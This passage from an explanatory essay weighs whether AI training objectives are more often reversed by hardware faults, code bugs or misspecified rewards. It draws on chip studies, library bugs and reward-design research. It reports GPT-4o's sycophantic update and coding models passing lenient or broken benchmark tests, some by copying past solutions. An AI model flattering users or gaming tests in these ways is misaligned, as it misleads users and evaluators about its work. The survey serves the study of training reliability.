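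The experiments were limited to one machine at a time and to pre-training runs that were short by commercial standards. Taking the measurements also slowed the hardware, which made some faults rarer. But each test model trained entirely on a faulty machine, whereas in a large cluster healthy machines would dilute the errors.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found a similar range of effects in models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Some faults looked like harmless noise, while others caused spikes in the loss, spreading NaNs or lasting changes to the weights. They propose watching for suspicious updates and repeating the latest training step when one appears. *TrainSDC* (2026) warns that the largest immediate error isn't always the most harmful, because some errors fade while others bias later updates.

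That warning matters here because an alarm for sudden spikes would miss a small, persistent bias. But a bias has to push consistently in a particular direction to give a model a new goal, and nothing about a defective multiplier makes its errors push towards the opposite of what the developers want.

### The few bits that could reverse an objective

Some stored values matter much more than a single weight. If the polite-reply company has 60,000 labels, flipping one of them spoils one comparison. But if the file also contains a setting that records whether the preferred reply comes first or second in each pair, flipping that one bit reverses every label, just as the programmer's mistake did.

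A similar weak point can exist during reinforcement learning. Some training programs rescale every score from the reward model by multiplying it by one stored number. If that number's sign bit flips, every later score has the wrong sign. If the program applies the KL penalty after rescaling, this has the same effect as the GPT-2 bug.

Memory error rates from Google's old servers give a rough estimate of how likely such a bit is to flip. At 25,000 to 70,000 errors per billion hours per megabit, one particular bit would have an expected 3 to 9 errors per 100 million runs of 54 days. The real chance is probably much lower because the average includes broken cells that fail thousands of times, and because ECC corrects single flips. A program with 1,000 such bits would have an expected 3 to 9 errors per 100,000 runs, again before any correction.

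The estimate covers only memory. A defective processor could also misread a correct setting, and it might do so repeatedly, since defective chips repeat their mistakes. To reverse an objective, though, it would have to get that one step wrong consistently while doing nearly everything else right. The same chips can also crash or hang, which makes them easier to notice. Mitra and colleagues list security keys and metadata among the most damaging things for a chip to corrupt, but the harm they describe is people losing access to their data and services.

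Restarting the program might not clear the error. Large training runs regularly save checkpoints, copies of the model's state from which they can restart after a failure. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* estimates that a cluster of 16,000 accelerators needs to save one about every nine minutes. If the program saves its reward settings with the model, a flipped value could be saved within minutes, and a restart would reload it. A checksum on the checkpoint would not catch the error because the program would calculate it from the flipped value.

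Developers can easily protect these few values by keeping several copies or by reloading them from a file that the program cannot change. Programming mistakes are a greater concern than hardware faults because one wrong keystroke can reverse the same setting, as an edit to the code did in the GPT-2 experiment.

### The Airbus A320 recall

In a recent aviation incident, a flipped bit apparently did cause harm, though a software change probably contributed. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly pitched down. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and diverted to Tampa, and 22 people had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that reproduces records from the US National Transportation Safety Board.

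Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Regulators ordered airlines to fix the affected aircraft, around 6,000 according to SIDC, before their next passenger flight. The fix was to the elevator and aileron computer, which moves the control surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes Airbus's notice to operators, which identified a vulnerability in one type of this computer when it ran software version L104. In the worst case, the elevator could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. The remedy was to go back to the previous version, L103+.

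Airbus had designed the newer software to protect against loss of control in flight, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*.

Nobody has proved that radiation caused the incident. According to SIDC, Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out everything except a particle strike. No burst of solar protons was under way that day, so SIDC considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more plausible than the solar radiation Airbus mentioned. Three passengers have sued the airline, Airbus and Thales, which makes the computer. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, their lawyers point out that French investigators mentioned a switchover between flight computers but did not mention radiation. Both explanations could be true, since a corrupted value could have triggered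 the switchover.

Daniels (2026), an engineer who helped write landing-gear software for the Airbus A380, explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that aircraft usually survive a flipped bit because three channels do the same calculation and outvote one that disagrees. His team also kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted, so that the software could detect and restore a damaged copy. He suspects that things went wrong because the L104 update added a function that the other channels didn't check and that lacked such copies, but he says this is a guess.

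The investigation was still open when he wrote in May 2026, but Airbus's preliminary assessment, according to NTSB Reports, names the software's design as a possible contributing factor. If so, the case doesn't fit a single category. The flip would be a hardware fault, but the missing protection would be an implementation error if Airbus's requirements called for it and a specification error if they didn't. Thales said that its computer met Airbus's specifications and that the company was not responsible for the software, according to *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα*, a Greek news report from Reporter.gr.

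Aircraft running the old software were exposed to the same radiation as those running the new version, but Airbus considered the old version safe enough to return to. The change in risk came from the software, so even a perfect measurement of how often particles strike the computer would not have predicted it. Similarly, a developer who removes a check from a training program could make an ordinary hardware fault more dangerous without making it more frequent.

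## How often does AI training code contain mistakes?

Mistakes in the code that trains language models are common, and many give no sign of trouble. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon found 61 problems in September and October 2026 while testing five language models on three training frameworks, the software that runs the training. Of these problems, 32 caused no crash or error message, and the training loss kept falling.

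### Known faults per thousand lines

Software engineers usually measure how often code contains mistakes by its defect density, the number of known faults per thousand lines. The count includes faults that reviewers and testers found before release and faults that users reported afterwards. The result depends on whether comments count as lines, whether a misspelt menu counts as a fault, and how long users have had to report faults. A team can also lower its measured density by testing less. A low figure for safety-critical code, such as flight-control software, therefore means little without evidence of how thoroughly people looked for faults.

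The known faults are also only part of the total. Two reviewers working separately can roughly estimate how many remain unfound. Suppose one finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists, so that together they have found 25. The second reviewer caught 10 of the first one's 20, which suggests she catches about half of all the faults. If her 15 are half the total, the program contains 30, and five are still unfound.

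This method, called capture–recapture, came from biologists counting animals. It assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. In practice both reviewers will miss the hard ones, so the true total is probably above 30.

### What people report when machine learning goes wrong

Bugs per line of code is an awkward measure for machine learning because a bug-free program can still train a bad model, for example from unbalanced data. Researchers have mostly collected and classified faults instead. For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) studied people who build systems with TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch, three popular deep-learning libraries. They read 1,059 documents from the code-hosting site GitHub and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners.

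Humbatova and colleagues found 149 relevant faults in the documents and 226 in the interviews, and sorted them into 92 types. A review of public records alone would have missed the 27 types that came up only in the interviews. They then surveyed another 21 developers, at least half of whom had encountered each of 13 of the 15 broader categories. The survey did not measure how many faults a typical project has.

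The study also excluded ordinary bugs. When the researchers inspected 100 random records of fixes and bug reports, 97 had nothing to do with deep learning. Counting only machine-learning faults would therefore miss most of the bugs in machine-learning software.

*muPRL* (2024), a study of testing for reinforcement learning, lists faults that directly affect the reward, such as poorly designed reward functions, mistakes in normalising rewards (putting them on a standard scale) and mistakes in the extra rewards programmers add to speed up learning.

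### Counting the silent ones

A silent bug produces a wrong result without a crash or an error message. Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues looked for silent bugs in 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras (*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, 2021). Three reviewers read the reports independently and kept a case only if the developers had acknowledged the bug, somebody could reproduce it, and a later version fixed it. This left 77 cases, or 6.6%. In one, a user trained a small model to 100% accuracy, saved it, loaded it and got 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing between two answers.

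Wen and colleagues cite a higher figure from a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks, in which 24.3% of the bugs gave incorrect results without a crash. The two percentages have different denominators, because the Keras reports included users' own misunderstandings while the other study started from confirmed bugs. Both depend on somebody noticing a problem, which is difficult when a bug is silent.

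The Amazon team's figures are more informative because the team deliberately searched for bugs. It compared each part of training with a trusted reference produced independently of the code under test. For instance, it checked the gradient by running the same training step in the framework and in the model's own published code. It divided the size of the difference between the two gradients by the size of the reference gradient, the same error measure used in the experiments on faulty chips. A component fails if the error is more than four times the larger of two measured noise levels. Healthy runs stayed below 3.44 times the noise, and the runs with a known defect that failed the test were at 4.35 times or more. The gap is fairly narrow, and a bug with a smaller effect on the gradient would pass.

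The team tested 13 combinations of framework and model, so it found an average of nearly five problems per combination, two or three of them silent. An ordinary training run probably has fewer, because these models had new components that few people had trained, and the team deliberately tried many settings that a given user would never choose. The average is also slightly off, because the team counted a cause that affected several models on one framework as one problem.

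Even so, full training runs were bad at revealing silent problems. Comparisons with a reference caught 29 of the 32 problems first, reading the code caught two, and full runs caught one. At least 16 were present in runs that passed the team's checks for stable training.

### Why the loss still falls

Training lowers whatever number the code calculates, even if it is the wrong one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a sign error first in its table of common bugs for methods that maximise the average reward J. The standard software only minimises, so programmers give it −J as the loss. If they forget the minus sign, the software minimises J, and the model gets worse while the loss falls steadily, as it would in correct code.

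Other bugs stay hidden because the rest of the model adjusts to them. When one framework loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it swapped the rows and columns of a matrix in each of the model's 32 experts, parts that specialise in different inputs. The matrices were square, so their shapes still matched. The loss started at 17.08, compared with 1.48 for a correct load. This means the intact model typically gave the right next token (a word or part of one) a probability of about 23%, while the scrambled one gave it about one in 26 million. Yet the loss fell once training began, and the run passed the checks for stable training. The problem would have been obvious to someone who knew the right starting loss, but not from the slope of the curve alone.

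A bug can also waste most of the training signal while leaving enough for the model to improve. In another of the Amazon cases, the framework stored weights in a low-precision 16-bit format. In that format, the next number above 0.75 is about 0.754, so adding 0.000005 to a weight of 0.75 leaves it unchanged. The loss looked normal even though 92% of the sampled weights that a training step should have changed stayed the same.

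A rising reward is no better as evidence. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed reinforcement-learning runs, Verma (2026) mentions one in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma also points out that most published runs are ones that worked.

### How many things have to be right

A working reward depends on many small decisions. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced an early OpenAI experiment on summarising forum posts and listed 25 details that they had to settle. (PPO is the reinforcement-learning algorithm that OpenAI used.)

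One possible mistake is reading the reward model's score at the wrong token. The model outputs a number at every token of a summary, but its training makes only the number at the special end-of-text token meaningful. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the score is 0.65 at the end token, 0.24 one position earlier, and −1.83 two positions earlier, so an error of two positions would turn a good score into a bad one.

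Summaries have different lengths, so the program fills the leftover space with a padding token. To find the end token, the code looks for the first padding token and steps back one place. Many programmers use the end token as padding too, for convenience. The code would then find the end token itself, step back one place, and read the 0.24 before it. This might do little harm if the reward model was trained with the same error, because the meaningful score would also be one place earlier. The error is dangerous when one program trains the reward model and another, with a different convention, uses it.

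Huang and colleagues also penalize summaries that never reach an end token by giving them a fixed score of −1. This works as a penalty only if other summaries usually score higher. Huang and colleagues shift the reward model's output so that human-written summaries average zero, which puts −1 below that average. If a programmer forgot the shift and ordinary summaries averaged −5, a model could gain four points by never stopping. The line that sets the penalty and the line that computes the reward would each look correct by itself. Even in the paper, one complete summary scores −3.4, which is worse than the penalty for not finishing.

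Another possible mistake here is leaving on dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a model during training. Two calculations of the same probability then give different results, which makes the KL penalty unreliable.

If a team has a 99% chance of getting each of the 25 details right, and the mistakes are independent, its chance of getting all of them right is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. More than one such team in five would make at least one mistake. Many of those mistakes would be harmless. For example, padding on the left instead of the right changed the average score of the largest reward model by only about 0.0005.

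### Bugs that lasted for years

Shared libraries spread these mistakes. The examples in Hugging Face's TRL, a popular library for training language models on preferences and rewards, used the end token as padding. TRL excludes padding from training, so the end token was excluded too and the model never learned to stop. Huang and colleagues warned against the practice in 2024. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that TRL had since fixed the problem. Amazon's engineers ran into a similar problem in 2026, when a framework left the end-of-reply token out of training for a new model, GLM-5.3-Flash.

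A mistake in averaging lasted longer. When a batch of examples is too big for memory, the program splits it into smaller batches and combines the results. It should add up the loss over all tokens and divide by the number of tokens. Many programs instead averaged the loss within each small batch, then averaged those averages.

Suppose one small batch has 10 tokens with a loss of 2 each and another has 90 tokens with a loss of 1 each. The correct average is

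(10 × 2 + 90 × 1) / 100 = 1.1

but the average of the averages is (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5. Each token in the short batch counts nine times as much as a token in the long one, so the model learns too much from short answers.

According to Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), someone first noticed the gradient accumulation error in 2021, but it got little attention until another user rediscovered it in October 2024. A day later, Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) confirmed that the company's own training software had the error. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* describes a long history of the error being patched and then appearing again. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech et al., 2026) reports that the library verl fixed its version in November 2025, but that OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory still had the error when the paper was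 written, about five years after the first report.

Limozin and colleagues also found a worse bug, in Microsoft's DeepSpeed library. A code change introduced it in September 2024, and it affected people who saved memory by moving part of the calculation off the GPU. The program was supposed to copy the gradient across after every small batch, but one line was in the wrong branch of an if-statement, so the program copied only the first batch's gradient. With eight small batches, seven-eighths of the data would have had no effect. They reported the bug in April 2026, about 19 months after it appeared, and DeepSpeed accepted their fix.

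A model trained with both the averaging bug and the DeepSpeed bug scored an average of 48.3 on a set of mostly mathematical tests. Fixing only the averaging bug raised this to 49.1, fixing only the DeepSpeed bug raised it to 53.4, and fixing both raised it to 54.0. A model trained with a separate library that didn't have the DeepSpeed bug scored 53.8. Several research groups had meanwhile announced training methods that beat the standard one, partly because the version they compared against had bugs. The corrected standard method beat all of these methods on mathematics.

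These people were paying attention to the numbers but still missed a 5-point loss, because nobody knew what the right score was. The gap showed up only when someone compared two independent libraries.

In a more recent case, TRL corrected the KL penalty for one setting with an average over the whole reply, when it should have used a separate value for each token. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the reward curves looked as expected, and a contributor found the error by checking TRL's code against another source.

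These library bugs made models ramble, weighted some examples too heavily or threw away data, but none reversed an objective. That is somewhat reassuring, but probably less than it seems, because the list only includes bugs that weren't caught quickly. A sign error in a popular library would ruin so many runs that users would complain within days. Sign errors are more worrying in code that only one company uses, where a reversal could go unreported.

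### Checking the rules instead of the loss

In 2022, Hugging Face was training BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, on 384 GPUs. Several GPUs held copies of some small parts of the model. These copies should have stayed identical, but a DeepSpeed bug updated them differently and they drifted apart, while the loss still looked fine. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the problem went undetected for 10 days, until developers came across it while investigating something else. The paper also mentions BloombergGPT, a financial language model whose training applied weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) to every parameter by mistake.

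Their remedy, TrainCheck, records small, well-tested training programs and infers rules that always hold in them, such as "copies of the same weights stay equal". It then checks those rules while another model trains. The researchers reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck caught 18, each within one training step of the error starting. Three methods that look for unusual behaviour in the loss, accuracy and similar measures caught two of the 20 between them. TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs.

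This is a strong result for mistakes in the mechanics of training, but a weaker one for mistakes in the objective. If the polite-reply company's script swaps the preferred and rejected replies in every pair, TrainCheck would probably not detect the mistake, because the copies still match, the weights still update and the data still has the right shape.

### When AI systems write the code

AI systems now write much of the code at leading laboratories, including code for training other AI systems. Wen and colleagues mention two examples. One AI agent writes kernels, small programs that carry out a chip's basic operations, for Meta's MTIA processors, and each operation counts as done when it passes a set of tests. The other agent, ForgeTrain, builds an entire training engine without human involvement. The engine must match a trusted framework bit for bit on selected values before the agent tries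 to make it faster.

Matching a trusted framework is a demanding test, but an engine that matches it also reproduces its bugs. For example, an engine that exactly copied DeepSpeed's memory-saving code in 2025 would have discarded the same gradients as DeepSpeed.

AI tools could make each code change more reliable and still leave more mistakes in the code overall. Suppose people make 1,000 changes a year, 2% contain a mistake, and reviewers miss a fifth of the mistakes, so four get through. Now suppose AI tools make 5,000 changes and only 1% contain a mistake, but reviewers have less time for each change and miss two-fifths of the mistakes, so twenty get through. These numbers are invented, and better tools could just as easily improve review. A benchmark would measure the AI's error rate, but the number of mistakes that get through also depends on the number of changes and the share of mistakes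 that reviewers miss.

Tests also need to be independent of the code they check. If the same model writes both, both may contain the same error. For example, if the model wrongly treats the first reply in each pair as the rejected one, its code will reverse the labels and its test will confirm that they are reversed. Amazon's rule that a reference must not come from the code under test guards against this.

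AI review can clearly help. A coding agent did Amazon's testing and spotted the scrambled experts in gpt-oss-20b by reading the code. But a person approved the agent's plans and confirmed each problem, so we can't infer from the 61 problems how well the agent would have done alone.

### Bug, broken chip or stray particle?

When a training run produces a wrong result that nobody can explain, the cause is more likely to be a programming mistake than a hardware fault. Jiang and colleagues traced 88 silent errors to their sources. Users' own code and the frameworks each accounted for 32%, mathematical operations for 12%, compilers for 8% and other causes for 4%. Hardware, including its driver software, accounted for the other 12%.

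That suggests odds of about seven to one in favour of a programming mistake. But most of the 88 came from GitHub, where people report software bugs, so hardware faults are probably under-represented. The size of the run also matters. Meta attributed six interruptions of its 54-day Llama 3 run to silent hardware corruption, more than the two or three silent software problems Amazon found per combination. Hardware faults and programming mistakes may be about equally common on a very large cluster. But a hardware fault usually starts on one machine, while a programming mistake affects every machine that runs the code.

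Engineers can identify the cause of an error much more reliably than these starting odds allow by running the calculation again, on the same machine and on others. An error caused by a programming mistake usually recurs on any machine. One caused by a defective chip recurs only on the machine with that chip, and not every time, while one caused by a momentary bit flip does not recur.

To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply the starting chance of each cause by the probability that it would produce the rerun's result, then rescale so that the chances add up to 100%. We assume starting chances of 88% for a programming mistake, 11% for a defective chip and 1% for a momentary flip, since defective chips seem to be a more common source of wrong values than flips. We also assume that a programming mistake recurs on a second machine 90% of the time and, when it doesn't, recurs on the original machine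 10% of the time. For a defective chip, we assume the error has a 1% chance of appearing on the second machine and, when it doesn't, a 50% chance of recurring on the original machine.

If the error recurs on neither machine, the three products are

- programming mistake: 0.88 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.079
- defective chip: 0.11 × 0.99 × 0.5 ≈ 0.054
- momentary flip: 0.01 × 1 × 1 = 0.01

Dividing each by their sum gives the last column of the table.

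| Cause | Before any rerun | Recurs on a second machine | Recurs only on the original | Recurs on neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming mistake | 88% | 99.9% | 14% | 55% |
| Defective chip | 11% | 0.1% | 86% | 38% |
| Momentary flip | 1% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

An error that recurs on a second machine is almost certainly a programming mistake. The probability is about 99% even with equal starting odds. When an error vanishes (last column), a cosmic ray is the least likely of the three causes with these numbers, although people tend to blame one. This is because bugs that depend on timing and chips that fail occasionally also cause errors that vanish.

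The rerun has to be exact. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), a study of faulty GPUs at ByteDance, found that chips that pass general stress tests often fail on particular training data. The company's diagnostic system therefore replays the same work with the same data, and it has handled 40 incidents this way. A smaller rerun can also miss software bugs that appear only when many machines work together.

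Engineers also need to restart training from a checkpoint saved before the error first appeared, because if a checkpoint contains a flipped bit, the error will recur on every machine and look like a software bug.

For a reversed objective, the odds favour a programming mistake over a hardware fault much more strongly. If one programming mistake in 1,000 reverses the objective, and one hardware fault in a million does, the starting odds of seven to one become about 7,000 to one. Both rates are guesses, but the hardware rate is lower because few stored values could reverse an objective.

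A rerun can't detect a specification error at all. If the raters preferred flattery, the code will faithfully produce a flatterer on every machine.

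## How often do developers specify the wrong objective?

Specification errors are harder to count than bugs because there is usually no correct answer to compare an objective with. Amazon's engineers could check a gradient against a trusted version of the same calculation, but the polite-reply company has no trusted statement of what it wants. Its managers may disagree about whether a reply that softens bad news is courteous or evasive.

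Almost every written objective is wrong in some situation. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) points out that designers write a reward with certain situations in mind, and that the same reward may produce bad behaviour in others. The paper suggests that an AI system should treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the goal itself. If this is right, the share of objectives with some error is close to 100%, which tells us very little. It is more useful to estimate the share with an error above a stated severity, such as one bad enough to make the company withdraw the model.

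### Rewards for self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found a way to count serious errors without knowing the perfect objective. They chose pairs of drives that almost anyone would rank the same way and checked whether published reward functions (the formulas that calculate the reward) ranked them that way too. They collected 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and examined ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its task, so they wrote to the researchers for the missing details.

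One comparison is between a car that stays parked and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Scores for both could be calculated under nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher than staying parked.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward function gives 100 points for a complete trip, in proportion to the distance covered, and subtracts 10 for a crash. A parked car scores 0, and a car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 10 = 40. Raising the penalty to 150 lowers the crash to −100 and corrects the ranking, but the function is still far too tolerant. If q is the chance of a crash on each trip, driving and staying parked have the same average score when

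100(1 − q) − 100q = 0

which gives q = 1/2. A car that crashed on 40% of its trips would still score better than one that never moved. To set the break-even point at one crash in 10,000 trips, the designers would need a penalty of about a million points.

Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for the nine published functions. Even the lowest was about 2,000 times a rough estimate of the crash rate per kilometre for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. The error rate for these functions is therefore 78% or 100%, depending on which mistake counts as serious.

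Both figures come from research projects rather than cars on sale, and one of the nine was for a racing video game. Some designers may also have kept the penalty low because an untrained system crashes constantly, and a heavy penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this is a problem, but suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

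At least 13 of the 19 papers also rewarded ways of driving rather than results. One penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. All eight research teams that described their design process had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the system drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in these rewards, perhaps because this process had already removed them. It would still miss mistakes that appear only in situations nobody tried. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the field still gave too little attention to reward design, and noted that a good driving reward also depends on the region, the weather and the surroundings.

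### Thirty experts and a simple task

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem of having no known right answer by choosing a task where the right answer is obvious. A simulated agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its true score is the number of time steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

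The researchers recruited 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, 17 of them PhD students. Each had an hour to train the best agent they could, which included choosing a reward for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers then checked whether the best behaviour under each person's reward also achieved the highest possible true score.

Of the 30 reward functions, 25 (83%) passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 (53%) therefore failed to specify the task. The computer chose the corners at random for each training run, so a participant could see a faulty reward work perfectly because the layout happened to be easy.

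One participant reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be free of thirst than of hunger. The resulting rewards were

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best strategy under these numbers is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the numbers look sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps away. An agent that reaches it without becoming thirsty can eat for about ten steps on average, earning 0.7 points more per step than it would by drinking, or about 7 in total. It then has to walk back thirsty for nine steps, losing 1.3 points per step compared with staying at the water, or nearly 12 in total. Even a lucky trip therefore earns about 5 points less than staying at the water.

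Most participants (83%) ranked the states in this way, and only 30% mentioned that the agent would add up its rewards over time. They could have avoided the problem by giving one point for each step without hunger and zero otherwise, since every available algorithm could learn from that reward, but all except one participant added other rewards.

The 53% probably overstates how often a professional team would make such a mistake, because these participants worked alone for an hour and nobody reviewed their rewards. But their job was also far easier than most developers', because they knew exactly what the agent was supposed to achieve and had only four numbers to choose.

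### Labels and the people who write them

The reward for a language model often comes from human labels, so errors in the labels can become errors in the objective. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. A program flagged suspicious labels, and five paid workers reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest collections, where workers reviewed only a sample of the flagged examples. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

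On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches. The true rates are probably higher, because nobody checked the labels that the program didn't flag.

Northcutt and colleagues found that 2,916 of 50,000 labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, were wrong, or 5.8%. Most of the workers checking the labels agreed on a single replacement for only 1,428 of these. For the rest, they thought that the original label and the suggested replacement both fitted or that neither did, or they reached no majority. If only those 1,428 count as errors, the rate falls to 2.9%. The mistakes were mostly systematic, and larger models reproduced them more than smaller ones did. A more capable model may therefore learn the labellers' mistakes more faithfully.

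Preference labels are harder to check than photograph labels. OpenAI's researchers and its GPT-2 labellers often chose different texts, but their disagreement doesn't show who was wrong. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a reward function matches a person's stated preferences. It warns that the measure may mislead if those preferences don't reflect what the person really believes.

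### The labellers who rewarded copying

The GPT-2 model that learned to copy its summaries from the source text is an example of this problem. OpenAI collected 60,000 four-way comparisons for each of its main summarisation models. Copying sentences is an easy way to avoid inventing anything, and 29 of the 30 news summaries that the researchers checked from the trained model were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the original GPT-2.

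The model had also learned to copy selectively. It copied the start of a news article 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article began with an uninformative preamble. But the labellers preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summaries.

The labellers preferred copied summaries to human-written ones, but the researchers thought the human summaries were accurate and conveyed the overall message better. They suspected that the labellers were saving time by choosing any summary that was copied. Asking the same labellers to judge the finished model could not reveal this, because they would take the same shortcut. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only have trained the model to copy more reliably.

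This was a specification error if OpenAI wanted good summaries, because the labels rewarded the wrong thing. If it wanted true statements, the labels worked fairly well. The researchers suggested asking labellers less ambiguous questions, such as to describe what is wrong with a summary, since two people may agree that a problem exists even if they disagree about which problem matters most.

### The GPT-4o update

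OpenAI had far more experience by April 2025, when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

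Two harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 and a flattering one 6, while user feedback gives them 5 and 9.

| Weight on user feedback | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Two changes that each move 20% of the weight to user feedback would each pass if tested separately, because the honest reply still scores higher at 20%. Together, the changes make training favour flattery.

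OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged flattery, and its staff had discussed the risk, but none of the tests it required before release measured flattery. The company gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the testers' doubts and released the update.

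OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier explanation in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The small user trial rewarded the same flaw as the training objective because both relied on people's immediate reactions. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the preceding year, and withdrew one for this error. That suggests a rate of roughly one in five, but one case is too few to estimate it confidently, and the count leaves out errors too mild to force a withdrawal.

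### When the answer key is wrong

When training models on programming and mathematics, developers can check answers automatically instead of relying on human opinion. Companies rarely publish these training tasks, but the public benchmarks that researchers use to compare models often have the same structure. A model receives a problem, and a program checks whether its answer is right. If the program is wrong, the benchmark score is misleading, and a training task built the same way would give a misleading reward.

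OpenAI audited two coding benchmarks in 2026 and described the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, corrected its mathematics benchmark the same year (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026).

| Benchmark | Problems in the denominator | Faulty | Share |
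|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that a model often failed | 82 | 59.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, AI-assisted review | 731 (all public problems) | 200 | 27.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, engineers' review | 731 (all public problems) | 249 | 34.1% |
| FrontierMath | 350 (all original problems) | 147 | 42% |

The 59.4% applies only to the SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI examined. Its o3 model had not consistently solved these in 64 attempts, and a faulty test is one reason a model would keep failing. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the share for the full set of 500 would be 16.4%. That is still high for a set in which three engineers had reviewed each problem before OpenAI included it.

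Most of the faulty tests in this audit were too strict. One required a function named "get_annotation", but that name wasn't in the problem description, so a correct solution with another name would fail. Other tests checked for work that wasn't part of the problem description. In one case, the tests covered three bugs, but the problem description included only one.

The detailed reviews of SWE-bench Pro covered only 286 problems that an automatic filter had flagged, so the percentages leave out any faults in the other 445. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which put the share of unsolvable problems at 15–24%. OpenAI's figures are higher partly because they also count problems whose tests are too lenient.

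Lenient tests are probably more dangerous for training than strict ones, because they reward a model for stopping before the work is complete, whereas a test that rejects every answer gives it little to learn from. The engineers considered lenient tests the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro's problems, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. The audit of SWE-bench Verified would have missed many problems with lenient tests, since models tend to pass them.

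Models evidently pass some broken problems. The best reported score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, but by the lower of OpenAI's two estimates, 27.4% of the problems were broken, which leaves only 72.6% sound. The top-scoring model therefore passed broken problems that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes, and cheating could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

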